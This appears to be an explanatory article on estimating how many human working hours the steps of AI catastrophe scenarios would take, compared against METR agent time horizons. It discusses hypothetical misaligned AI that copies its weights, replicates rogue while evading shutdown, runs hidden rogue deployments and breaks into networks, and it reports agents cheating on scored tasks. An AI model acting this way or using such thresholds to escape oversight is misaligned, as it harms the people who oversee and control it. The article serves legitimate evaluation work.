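# Estimating how long the tasks in AI catastrophe scenarios would take people

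## What is being estimated, and for whom

AI catastrophe scenarios describe how an AI system could do harm on a very large scale, usually because the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Nearly all of them involve a series of steps, such as earning money, copying the system's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to computers outside its developers' control, or speeding up AI research. One way to judge how close present AI is to managing such a step is to estimate how many hours of skilled human work it would take. Nobody knows the answer for most steps, because no person has performed them in full. Estimates are based on timed attempts at smaller tasks, expert judgement, finished projects or historical campaigns that resemble the step, and rough calculation. Few published works estimate the hours for a whole scenario, so a figure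 for one of its steps usually comes from a comparable task.

Hours are the natural unit because evaluators now rate AI agents in hours too. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, that works through a task by itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests such agents, introduced the rating when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks and ran AI agents on the same set for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The rating, called a time horizon, is the human working time of tasks that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It has little to do with how long the agent itself runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the notes to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

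Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best agents now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

An analyst who has estimated how long a scenario step would take people can compare the estimate with this rating and ask whether AI can do the step yet, or when it will be able to. The choice of test tasks suits that use. METR researcher David Rein explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the dangers METR worries about most depend on what AI can do in software, cybersecurity and AI research. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Adam Scholl described the hope of extending the trend to see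 when AI will gain the capabilities people most want advance warning of. One of these is substantial automation of AI research, for which METR had suggested a horizon of tens of hours.

The best agents now have that horizon, with mixed results. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a METR study claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic. Yet when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A step that depends on judgement may therefore be harder for an agent than the time it takes people would suggest.

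The idea predates the measurements. In a 2020 report on the computing power needed to train very capable AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the term "effective horizon length" for the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra expressed it in "subjective seconds". It is a property of the training problem, longer when the results of an action are noisy or slow to appear, and does not directly measure how long a person would need. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, quotes Cotra's definition but says its own usage comes more directly from Richard Ngo.

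Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. One-second tasks include answering trivia questions and recognising objects, one-hour tasks include problem sets and short articles, and one-month tasks include founding a startup and writing a large application. Ngo's scale compares the system's performance with the experts'. METR's rating also uses the time tasks take people, but it depends only on whether the agent reaches a pass mark.

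### The curve

METR fits a curve to each agent's test results. With t for the human working time of a task, in hours, and p for the agent's chance of completing it, the curve is

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number α reflects the agent's overall capability, and β reflects how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% time horizon, h, the two terms on the right cancel, so α = β·log₂(h). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with h in place of α.

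Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6, so that each doubling of a task's length multiplies its odds of success by about 0.55. This β is roughly consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A scenario step that takes a person 320 hours, or eight working weeks, is three doublings beyond the horizon, so the agent has roughly a 14% chance of completing it. If the 320-hour estimate is off by a factor of three, the agent's chance is about 30% if the step really takes 107 hours, or about 6% if it takes 960.

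It is unclear how far to trust the curve at such lengths. METR (2026) noted in March that its set of some 230 tasks contained none over 30 hours long. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times were estimated. The shape of the curve seems a smaller concern. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost evenly elsewhere. Most scenario steps would take a person far more than half an hour, so the flat stretch matters little for them.

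### Whose hours, and hours of what

Suppose three people work on a task for two weeks, at 40 hours a week each. Each person's working time is 80 hours, which excludes nights, waiting and other work. Their total labour is 240 person-hours, the sum of everyone's working time. The elapsed time, from start to finish, is two weeks, or 336 hours. AI agents are rated in working time. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, whereas a calendar month has about 730 hours. An analyst who reads that an operation "took a month" and enters 730 hours places the step about two doublings too far along the curve.

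A time estimate also has to specify who is doing the task. Rein thinks that timing a random person would tell us little, since such people do not do these tasks in the real world. METR instead hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They were low-context workers, meaning that they were skilled but new to the project, as a contractor would be.

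That second condition matters a great deal. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times, and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. So if the engineers who built a laboratory's security system say that they could get round it in ten hours, the figure to set against a time horizon might be anywhere from 50 to 180 hours. (The ratio comes from ordinary code fixes and may not carry over to break-ins.)

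Completion times vary widely even among low-context workers of the right profession. In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa granted that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster than the people METR hired. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

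Prior knowledge also complicates time estimates. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may take about equally long for people who can do each, although far fewer people can do the second. Rein agreed, and said METR wants to factor out expertise to get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires. Such a figure leaves out a specialist's years of training, which seems fair when the comparison is with a model that has read much of what specialists read.

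Leaving out the time a person spent learning beforehand seems less fair when the knowledge is not written down anywhere. One reader of Ngo's post gave the example of the physicist Edward Witten, whose years of private thought let him answer in a second questions about string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time. The same reader had spent a month or two working out a new type of laser sensor before the answers came quickly. Ngo replied that in such a case the task is the month of research, and the quick answers afterwards are not a fair test. A workable rule for scenario steps, then, might be to count the time a person needs to find out what that particular step requires, but not their general professional training.

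The time a task takes also depends on the tools people have, and those change quickly. In the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model, with help from one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. A figure for "a skilled person with AI help" goes out of date with the next model, so it needs the model's name beside it. A figure for a person without AI help stays accurate longer.

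Finally, a time estimate depends on what counts as finishing the task. How long it takes to "earn money", for example, depends on the sum. METR gives every task a pass mark. For its research-engineering tasks, which it rates at eight hours, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A higher mark would have made the same tasks take longer. Scenario writers seldom define success this precisely, so two analysts who estimate 50 and 500 hours for the same step may have different endpoints in mind.

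### Three figures for one step

Length on its own is a poor guide to difficulty, because some long tasks are just many short ones. METR gives the example of solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems, which it treats as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task. METR designs its test tasks so that people can't easily split them into independent parts and share them out. Its typical case is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

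Cotra, who now works at METR, took the point further in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, arguing that nobody can usefully split an hour's work on one failing test, and that a browser game that takes a day splits badly because its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project splits fairly well, and work that would take one person years should nearly always be split. If so, the longer a scenario step is, the less we can infer from its total hours about how hard any part of it is.

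Suppose that a scenario has an AI system open thirty online shops to raise money. The numbers here are invented. Planning the scheme takes a skilled person 60 hours, each shop takes 20 hours and needs nothing from the others, and tying the accounts together at the end takes 40. There are now three honest answers to the question of how long the step is:

- 700 hours in total person-hours (60, plus thirty times 20, plus 40).
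- 60 hours for the longest indivisible task, which is the planning.
- 120 hours for the longest chain of dependent tasks: the plan, then any one shop, then the accounts.

If the step is counted as 700 hours, an agent with a 40-hour time horizon has about an 8% chance of success; if it is counted as 60 hours, the chance is about 41%. The 60-hour figure is the one to compare with a time horizon, because METR's ratings come from indivisible tasks. Kwa also notes that those tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration, so it is unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean. The 700-hour total is still useful for estimating cost and how many copies of the agent the step would occupy.

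Using the 60 alone overstates the agent's chances, though, because it also has to open the thirty shops. At 20 hours apiece, its chance with each is about 65%, so its chance of getting them all right at the first attempt is close to zero. Success then depends on whether the agent notices a failed shop and can try again. It probably can with a shop, but it may not get a second try after a break-in that sets off an alarm. Repeated attempts also don't always help. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third.

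The 60 can also mislead because somebody must do the splitting. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no view of the whole to carry it out might be a two-month task. An estimator who lists the parts of a step and uses the time for the longest may get too low a figure, because drawing up the list could take longer than any part on it.

Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed the calendar time a large team would need as a better sign of a task's intrinsic difficulty than the time one person would need alone. This measure is close to the longest chain. Team time and solo time were nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours, the range of METR's tasks when Cotra wrote, but they can differ greatly for steps that take months. The longest chain also limits how soon a step could be finished, however many workers join in. In the example, the chain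 is 120 hours, which is three working weeks for people and probably much less for an agent. The wait for a bank to open the accounts is additional, and more labour would not remove it.

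## Timing people on the tasks themselves

The most direct way to learn how long a task takes people is to hire some and time them. METR calls each timed attempt a baseline. For the original time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Some tasks take three seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Others take a working day, such as rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster.

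Nearly all of the hours went into 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more, an average of about four and a half hours per attempt. The other 249 attempts were at tasks of 30 seconds or less, which METR needed to rate early language models that could do little else.

### From several attempts to one figure

People and AI agents work from the same materials. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task consists of written instructions, a field for the answer and a program that decides whether the answer passes. METR generally gives people the same means of working on the task as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It also paid extra for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.

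Most of the people METR hired had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. The software engineers among them had more experience than those in machine learning and cybersecurity, so METR's times for security tasks may be further from a specialist's best time than its times for ordinary programming. This is a drawback for scenario work, because the scenarios often involve break-ins.

Typically about four people attempt each task. METR rates the task by the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 16 hours and a fourth gives up after 10, the rating is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16, or about 5 hours. The ordinary average of the three successful times is higher, at 7.3 hours, because the 16-hour time affects it more.

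METR's Thomas Kwa estimates that, across METR's tasks, ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than geometric means. To compare a scenario step with a time horizon, an analyst should use the geometric mean, since METR built its scale from geometric means. To estimate what the step would cost, an analyst should use the ordinary average, because a project has to pay for the slow people's hours too.

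For costs, 25% is probably too small a correction, and adding 40% to a METR-style figure would be a better guess at a budget. The spread between people in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is a factor of 2.3. If that is one standard deviation, and the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve, the ordinary average of a large group is e^(s²/2) times its geometric mean, or about 1.4 times, where s is the natural logarithm of 2.3 (0.83). With three or four finishers per task, the expected gap is only about a quarter, because so small a group often includes nobody very slow.

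For its seven research-engineering tasks, METR instead fixes the time and measures the score. This design suits work with no natural end, including many scenario steps. To time "speed up AI research", for example, one could give people a week and measure how much faster the research goes. METR's pilot study with the fine-tuning script used this design.

### Where the timings run out

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks it rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, one fewer than before, and estimated the times for the other 26.

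According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole set, or about 66, have no valid timing. For those tasks METR relies on an expert's estimate or, in some cases, the time someone took during quality checks. If the two counts follow the same rule, 26 of the 66 are long tasks and 40 are shorter. Estimates would then account for more than four fifths of the long tasks and about a fifth of the rest.

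Long tasks lack timings partly because people fail them. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of 30 seconds or less, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at longer tasks, and METR treats a task's timings as invalid when too few people succeed. Cost is the other obstacle. Kwa describes both building the tasks and timing people on them as very expensive. Timing four people on a single scenario step of 320 hours would take up to 1,280 hours, about half as much as the original study. If people failed as often as they did on METR's longer tasks, only about two of the four would finish.

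METR may revise a task's human time even after publishing it. In the January revision, it changed the times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept, and for half of those it had also changed the task itself. It had found some descriptions confusing, some scoring programs faulty and some tasks too easy to cheat on. Anyone timing people on a scenario step should expect similar problems and test the task on a few people before paying for the real attempts.

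Newsroom America reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues also relied on estimates for its longest tasks, and that it added more open-ended ones. So when the best agents get a time horizon of about a working week, the accuracy of that figure depends on those estimates.

Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham had raised a version of this problem before the update. He pointed out that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if it systematically overestimates or underestimates the length of long tasks. Long tasks have little effect on the ratings of older agents, which fail nearly all of them, but they largely determine the ratings of new ones. Kwa thinks the estimate of the long-run doubling time still holds, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would barely change the slope of the trend. Both may be right,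 but an analyst who wants to know whether AI will manage a 320-hour step next year needs the recent rate of progress, which such an error could distort.

The estimates for recent models are therefore imprecise. In Planned Obsolescence in March 2026, Cotra gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributed the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, the guesswork in estimating how long they take people, and the fact that the model could already do most of the tasks. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

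Statistical choices also matter more once agents succeed at most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in how METR fitted its curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

### What moves the figure, and which way

METR leaves out failed attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. In the example above, the rating excludes the fourth person, who worked for 10 hours without finishing. The task would take that person more than 10 hours, at least twice its rating.

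Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studies that end before every patient has died or recovered, can use such incomplete times. Its simplest version assumes that someone still working on the task has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already worked. The estimated average is then the total hours everyone worked, including the person who failed, divided by the number of people who succeeded. That gives 32 hours divided by 3, or 10.7 hours, compared with 7.3 hours when the failure is left out.

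Kwa excludes failures because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. That is a good reason to ignore someone who misread the instructions, but a weaker one for ignoring someone who worked normally for six hours and then had to stop, because the task would have taken that person more than six hours. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, the agents' time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The agents' performance hadn't changed, but the tasks they had completed turned out to take people longer.

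A scenario analyst who timed people as METR does, dropping the failures, can reasonably compare the estimate for a step with the uncorrected time horizon, because both are too low by amounts that may be similar. An estimate that includes abandoned attempts, as one based on a large project's payroll would, should be compared with the higher horizon. The difference is modest. In the earlier example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon had a 14% chance of completing a 320-hour step, and raising the horizon by 28 to 47% brings that chance to between 17 and 19%.

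Some people failed because they gave up, so their motivation may have affected the results. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has tended to play down its figures for how often people succeed at tasks of different lengths, arguing that participants had too little incentive to complete the long ones. Poor incentives could bias the average time in either direction. Unmotivated people work slowly, which raises the average, but the people who would have taken longest are also the most likely to quit, which lowers it because their times are left out.

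*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates anyway. People completed only about half of the longer tasks, so an agent that completes half of them may already be as reliable as a person. On this view, requiring the same success rate at every length holds agents to a standard that people don't meet on long tasks. The alternative is to rate an agent by the length at which it becomes less reliable than people.

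The difficulty is that this rating can change enormously with small changes in the human data. Suppose that people's success follows the same kind of curve as an agent's, with its own constants α₀ and β₀. The two curves cross at the length t for which

log₂(t) = (α − α₀)/(β − β₀)

As the agent's β falls towards the people's β, the denominator approaches zero and t grows without limit. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* describes this result, and the figure in its title is about 840,000 years. Its author expects that people with better incentives would do better on long tasks. If so, agents would have to catch up again before t grew without limit. A rating that depends this much on contractors' effort is of little use for judging a scenario step.

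The largest effect is the 5- to 18-fold gap between newcomers and maintainers. METR accepts that its ratings probably overstate how long the work would take professionals in their own jobs. The ratio of newcomers' times to maintainers' times probably falls as tasks get longer, so a single ratio probably won't suit every expert's estimate. Much of a newcomer's extra time presumably goes on finding out where things are and how to test a change, which a person has to learn only once. If that takes five hours, a repair that takes a maintainer half an hour takes the newcomer 5.5 hours, or 11 times as long. On a task that takes a maintainer 40 hours, the same five hours add only an eighth to the time.

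There is some indirect support for this. Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software projects, using estimates of how long each repair would take someone who knows the code. These horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest one possible explanation is that the estimates understate a contractor's time more on the easier repairs. This would be expected if a contractor needs extra time to learn the surroundings only once.

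However, the ratio could stay high for some long steps. A newcomer to a well-kept software project can read its documentation and run its tests, but an intruder in another company's network may have neither, and may have to learn a new environment with each machine.

The scale could also be distorted by who attempted which task. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test this without data that METR has not published. If METR did, the time ratings for long tasks are too low relative to those for short tasks. Recent agents' time horizons would then be underestimated, and progress would be faster than METR's trend suggests. This is the only bias ErnestScribbler identifies that could noticeably change the doubling time. In every variation ErnestScribbler could test, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

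The time horizons are less stable. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but an error in the same direction across all the times matters much more. If METR's people were 2.3 times slower or faster than the people a scenario writer has in mind, a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours on the writer's scale. The agent's chance at the 320-hour step would then be between 7% and 25%. Deciding whose hours to count therefore matters more than choosing between kinds of average, and the decision is easy to state.

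### Which parts of a step can be timed

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Parts of a scenario step can have these properties, but a whole step almost never does. For example, if the step is stealing a model's weights, a tester could build an isolated copy of a server with a known weakness and time how long security professionals take to get in. It would be hard to time someone avoiding a real security team over several weeks, because the team would respond to what each intruder does, so each would face a different task.

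Steps that depend on other people are just as hard to time. Kwa notes that METR has no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a person, so its timings do not cover hiring somebody, persuading a supplier or negotiating a price. Such steps make up much of the work in many scenarios.

Automatic scoring also misses some of the work within a task. METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole, because work that passes the automatic checks can still have other faults. The human timings presumably have a related weakness, since they record how long people take to pass the checks, and producing work that others could use would take longer.

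For the thirty online shops, an analyst could time people on opening one shop, because the task stands alone and a program can check whether the shop takes an order. The 60 hours of planning are harder to time, because no program can score a plan and the analyst would have to wait months to judge it by the shops' earnings. The analyst could instead give several people 60 hours each and ask judges to compare their plans. This would show what people can produce in 60 hours, but somebody would still have to decide how good a plan needs to be for the scheme to work. For parts like this, most analysts will ask someone with experience how long the work would take, as METR does for most of its longest tasks.

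## Hours that experts have put on scenario tasks

Experts have rarely estimated how many hours a whole scenario step would take. METR came close in a November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's next models could bring about either of two steps that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One was AI research automation, in which AI makes AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise causes explosive progress. The other was rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run without people, and evades shutdown.

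### METR's 20 hours

METR measured the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then projected it six months ahead. It resampled its test results many times, and each resample gave a starting horizon and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It also moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had an equally capable model in-house before the release. METR treated the 97.5th percentile of the projections as the worst case, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed that most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and judged that a model at that level would still fall short of both steps.

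This makes 20 hours a lower bound on the horizon an AI would need. METR's argument holds equally well whether the true requirement is 25 hours or 25,000. An analyst who writes that rogue replication "takes 20 hours, according to METR" misreads the argument and makes AI look closer to rogue replication than METR thought it was.

The figure is also a score on software tests, not the length of a step. METR had found that agents do better on such tests than in messier settings. Agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. If some part of rogue replication took a person 20 hours, an agent would presumably need a test horizon well above 20 hours to have an even chance of completing it.

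METR's examples of tasks that it estimates would take an expert engineer more than 20 hours are ordinary software projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it, or writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. Two of the five examples were entirely hypothetical. How precisely someone specifies such a project matters a lot. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in March 2026 that agents working from very precise specifications had already built things like a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, far longer than the best agent's measured horizon at the time.

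For AI research, METR's reasoning is close to arithmetic. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the researchers' work, and that supervising it costs them r hours for every hour of work it takes over. The time they need falls to

(1 − a) + a·r

of what it was, and a tenfold speed-up requires this to be 0.1 or less. Even if AI did all the work, people could spend no more than a tenth of the time on checking that they would have spent on doing it. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes longer than that, at least in some areas. If AI did 95% of the work, the limit would be about three minutes of checking per hour.

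We can't work out r from an agent's time horizon. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that converting a horizon into a speed-up would require recording how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. A tenfold speed-up therefore can't be converted directly into a number of hours.

METR was less exact about rogue replication. It expected that an agent hiding from the police and fraud investigators would have to carry out much more complex operations, and far more reliably. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. Kwa reported in January 2026 that they were 40 to 100 times lower on visual computer-use tasks, partly because models had poor vision. At that ratio, an agent with a 20-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 12 to 30 minutes in work that depends on clicking through websites, which could include much of the work of opening accounts and renting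 servers. Models' vision has probably improved since, so the ratio may be out of date.

METR had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5 in August 2025. When it restated that conclusion in November, it gave the margin of safety as a gain in capability instead of hours. Further development was unlikely to reach either step if it added no more capability than GPT-5 had added over o3, an earlier OpenAI model. METR now thinks such margins are better defined by calendar time or computing power, because defining them by capability is circular.

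### After agents passed 20 hours

In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, nearly the worst case that METR had projected for OpenAI by April 2026. By the summer, METR could no longer tell whether a leading model's horizon was above or below 20 hours.

METR (2026) found in June that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. R&D World reported that discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, so it can't have relied on a comparison of hours when it concluded that Sol does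 not enable fully automated AI research.

METR's 2026 risk reports cover different questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the agents they use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports as the main finding that METR thought it plausible that these agents could have launched a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents working without people's knowledge, and that they had a motive to do so. A Meetup notice for a talk by METR's Thomas Broadley adds that the agents lacked the means to avoid detection indefinitely.

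"Going rogue" covers tasks of very different lengths, so estimates of hours need to distinguish starting a rogue deployment from sustaining one. In early 2026, when Opus 4.6 was the best released model (the companies' internal models may have been ahead of it), agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment inside a company but could not keep it hidden. Setting up outside a company is a different step, which METR had judged to need more than 20 hours.

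Setting the endpoint too late can also mislead. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and thought that Anthropic's case overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI could do all of the research. If so, an analyst who estimates the hours for full automation is using a later endpoint than the one that should cause concern. METR also thought that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

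METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether a company's agents are misaligned, whether they could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. None of these requires an estimate of human hours. The change makes sense for an evaluator with access to a company's staff and records, but an outside analyst judging a scenario step years ahead lacks that access and still needs an estimate in hours.

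### One year or 125 years

The AI Futures Project did estimate the requirement for one milestone, the Automated Coder, because its forecasting model needed an estimate. An Automated Coder is an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines the milestone as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

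In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasters extend METR's trend and guess which time horizon corresponds to the milestone. They say they base some of the model's parameters on data and others on intuition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, first put the required horizon at three years, at 80% success. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut it to one year in the spring because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His colleague Eli Lifland put it at 125 years.

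At METR's 167 working hours a month, an 80% horizon of one year is about 2,000 hours, and one of 125 years is about 250,000. If 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons at such lengths, Kokotajlo's one-year horizon corresponds to a 50% horizon of four to six years.

In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland attributed most of the disagreement to two things. Kokotajlo thinks that an Automated Coder could be less reliable, and that the tasks it must do are shorter. The difference in task length arises partly because one can count either total person-hours or the longest indivisible task when many people work in parallel. In the online-shop example, the total was 700 hours and the longest indivisible task was 60, and the gap could easily be much larger for the work of a whole coding staff. Kokotajlo also argues that the AI only needs to manage tasks long enough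 for it to start improving faster than the tasks get longer. Lifland did not feel he fully understood that argument.

When Lifland replaced Kokotajlo's one year with 125 years in the model, the forecast date of the Automated Coder moved only from October 2028 to December 2029. A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, which would take 25 months at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. They take 14 months in the model because it accounts for AI speeding up AI research and for doublings getting easier as horizons grow.

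This reassurance depends on the doublings speeding up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the parameter controlling this speedup could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and suggests that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine its value.

The AI Futures Project has since largely moved away from the requirement. Its forecasters write in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that the uplift is 2 today, that about 20 is required, and that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. The uplift minus one would then take 4.2 doublings,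 or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19.

This calculation requires an estimate of the uplift, but not of how long a task takes people. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR trial, which METR thinks was biased downwards, and the geometric mean of 4 from a survey of Anthropic staff. One reader of the update raised the more basic objection that however much faster AI makes engineers, that doesn't show that it can work without them.

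Scenario writers who need hours still have the published figures of one year and 125 years for coding automation, but the forecasters who published them no longer rely on them much. Those figures apply to one milestone in AI research, and the forecasters' figures for later milestones rest on chains of rough calculation.

### Times for cyber exercises

Experts have done more to estimate times for computer break-ins than for any other kind of scenario step. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated networks for AI agents to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack to take control of an entire corporate network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack, an average of about 38 minutes per step.

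AISI published that figure without a range and did not say how many experts it had asked or what it had asked them. If the figure came from one person, and security professionals differ as much as METR's testers did, another typical person might need anywhere from 9 to 46 hours. An average over several people would vary less.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so an AI had passed the 50% mark on a 20-hour exercise. The exercise is much easier than the scenario step it resembles, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the agent started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Someone attacking a real company wouldn't have these advantages, so 20 hours is probably too low for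 "break into a company's network", by an unknown amount.

AISI also tests agents on a larger set of short, self-contained security tasks. It timed experts on just over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest, which AISI says could be too high or too low. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few timings for those six. The two newest models it had tested at the time solved nearly all of them. The set doesn't help estimate how long an intrusion would take if it would occupy a person for weeks.

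Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, asked more experts. The work began with Sean Peters, who assigned human completion times of half a second to 25 hours to tasks from five existing test sets in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025). Peters later acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that those times had relied heavily on AI assistance rather than on professionals.

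Many of the longer times also came indirectly from competitions in which teams race to solve security puzzles. The organisers record when the first team solves each puzzle, and Peters used these times to estimate others. A reader of the study pointed out that these are the fastest team's times, not a typical expert's. Peters agreed and thought this could be a major reason the study's time horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

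Lyptus's later study used 291 tasks and tested with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The recruitment notice, Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, invited professionals to contribute real-world time data on tasks matched to their skills. Because of this matching, the times come from specialists and should be shorter than those of a security professional picked at random. The Decoder's summary does not include the spread of the experts' answers. Getting three answers per task would have required each expert to handle about 87 tasks on average.

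In the new study, the best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours, compared with six minutes for the best models in Peters's first study some eight months earlier. At the new study's doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon would have grown from six minutes to only about 16 in eight months. The remaining factor of about 12 presumably comes from changes in method, including the new human times, the new tasks and the amount of text the models could process in each attempt. Raising that last limit alone from two million to ten million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) increased the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An analyst who compares a 20-hour break-in with a cyber time horizon should therefore check who supplied the human times and how many tokens the agent could use.

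### How to ask for a time

Most of the problems with these figures come from vague questions. An expert asked "how long would it take to set up the online shops?" has to decide who is doing the work and what counts as finished, and another expert will decide differently.

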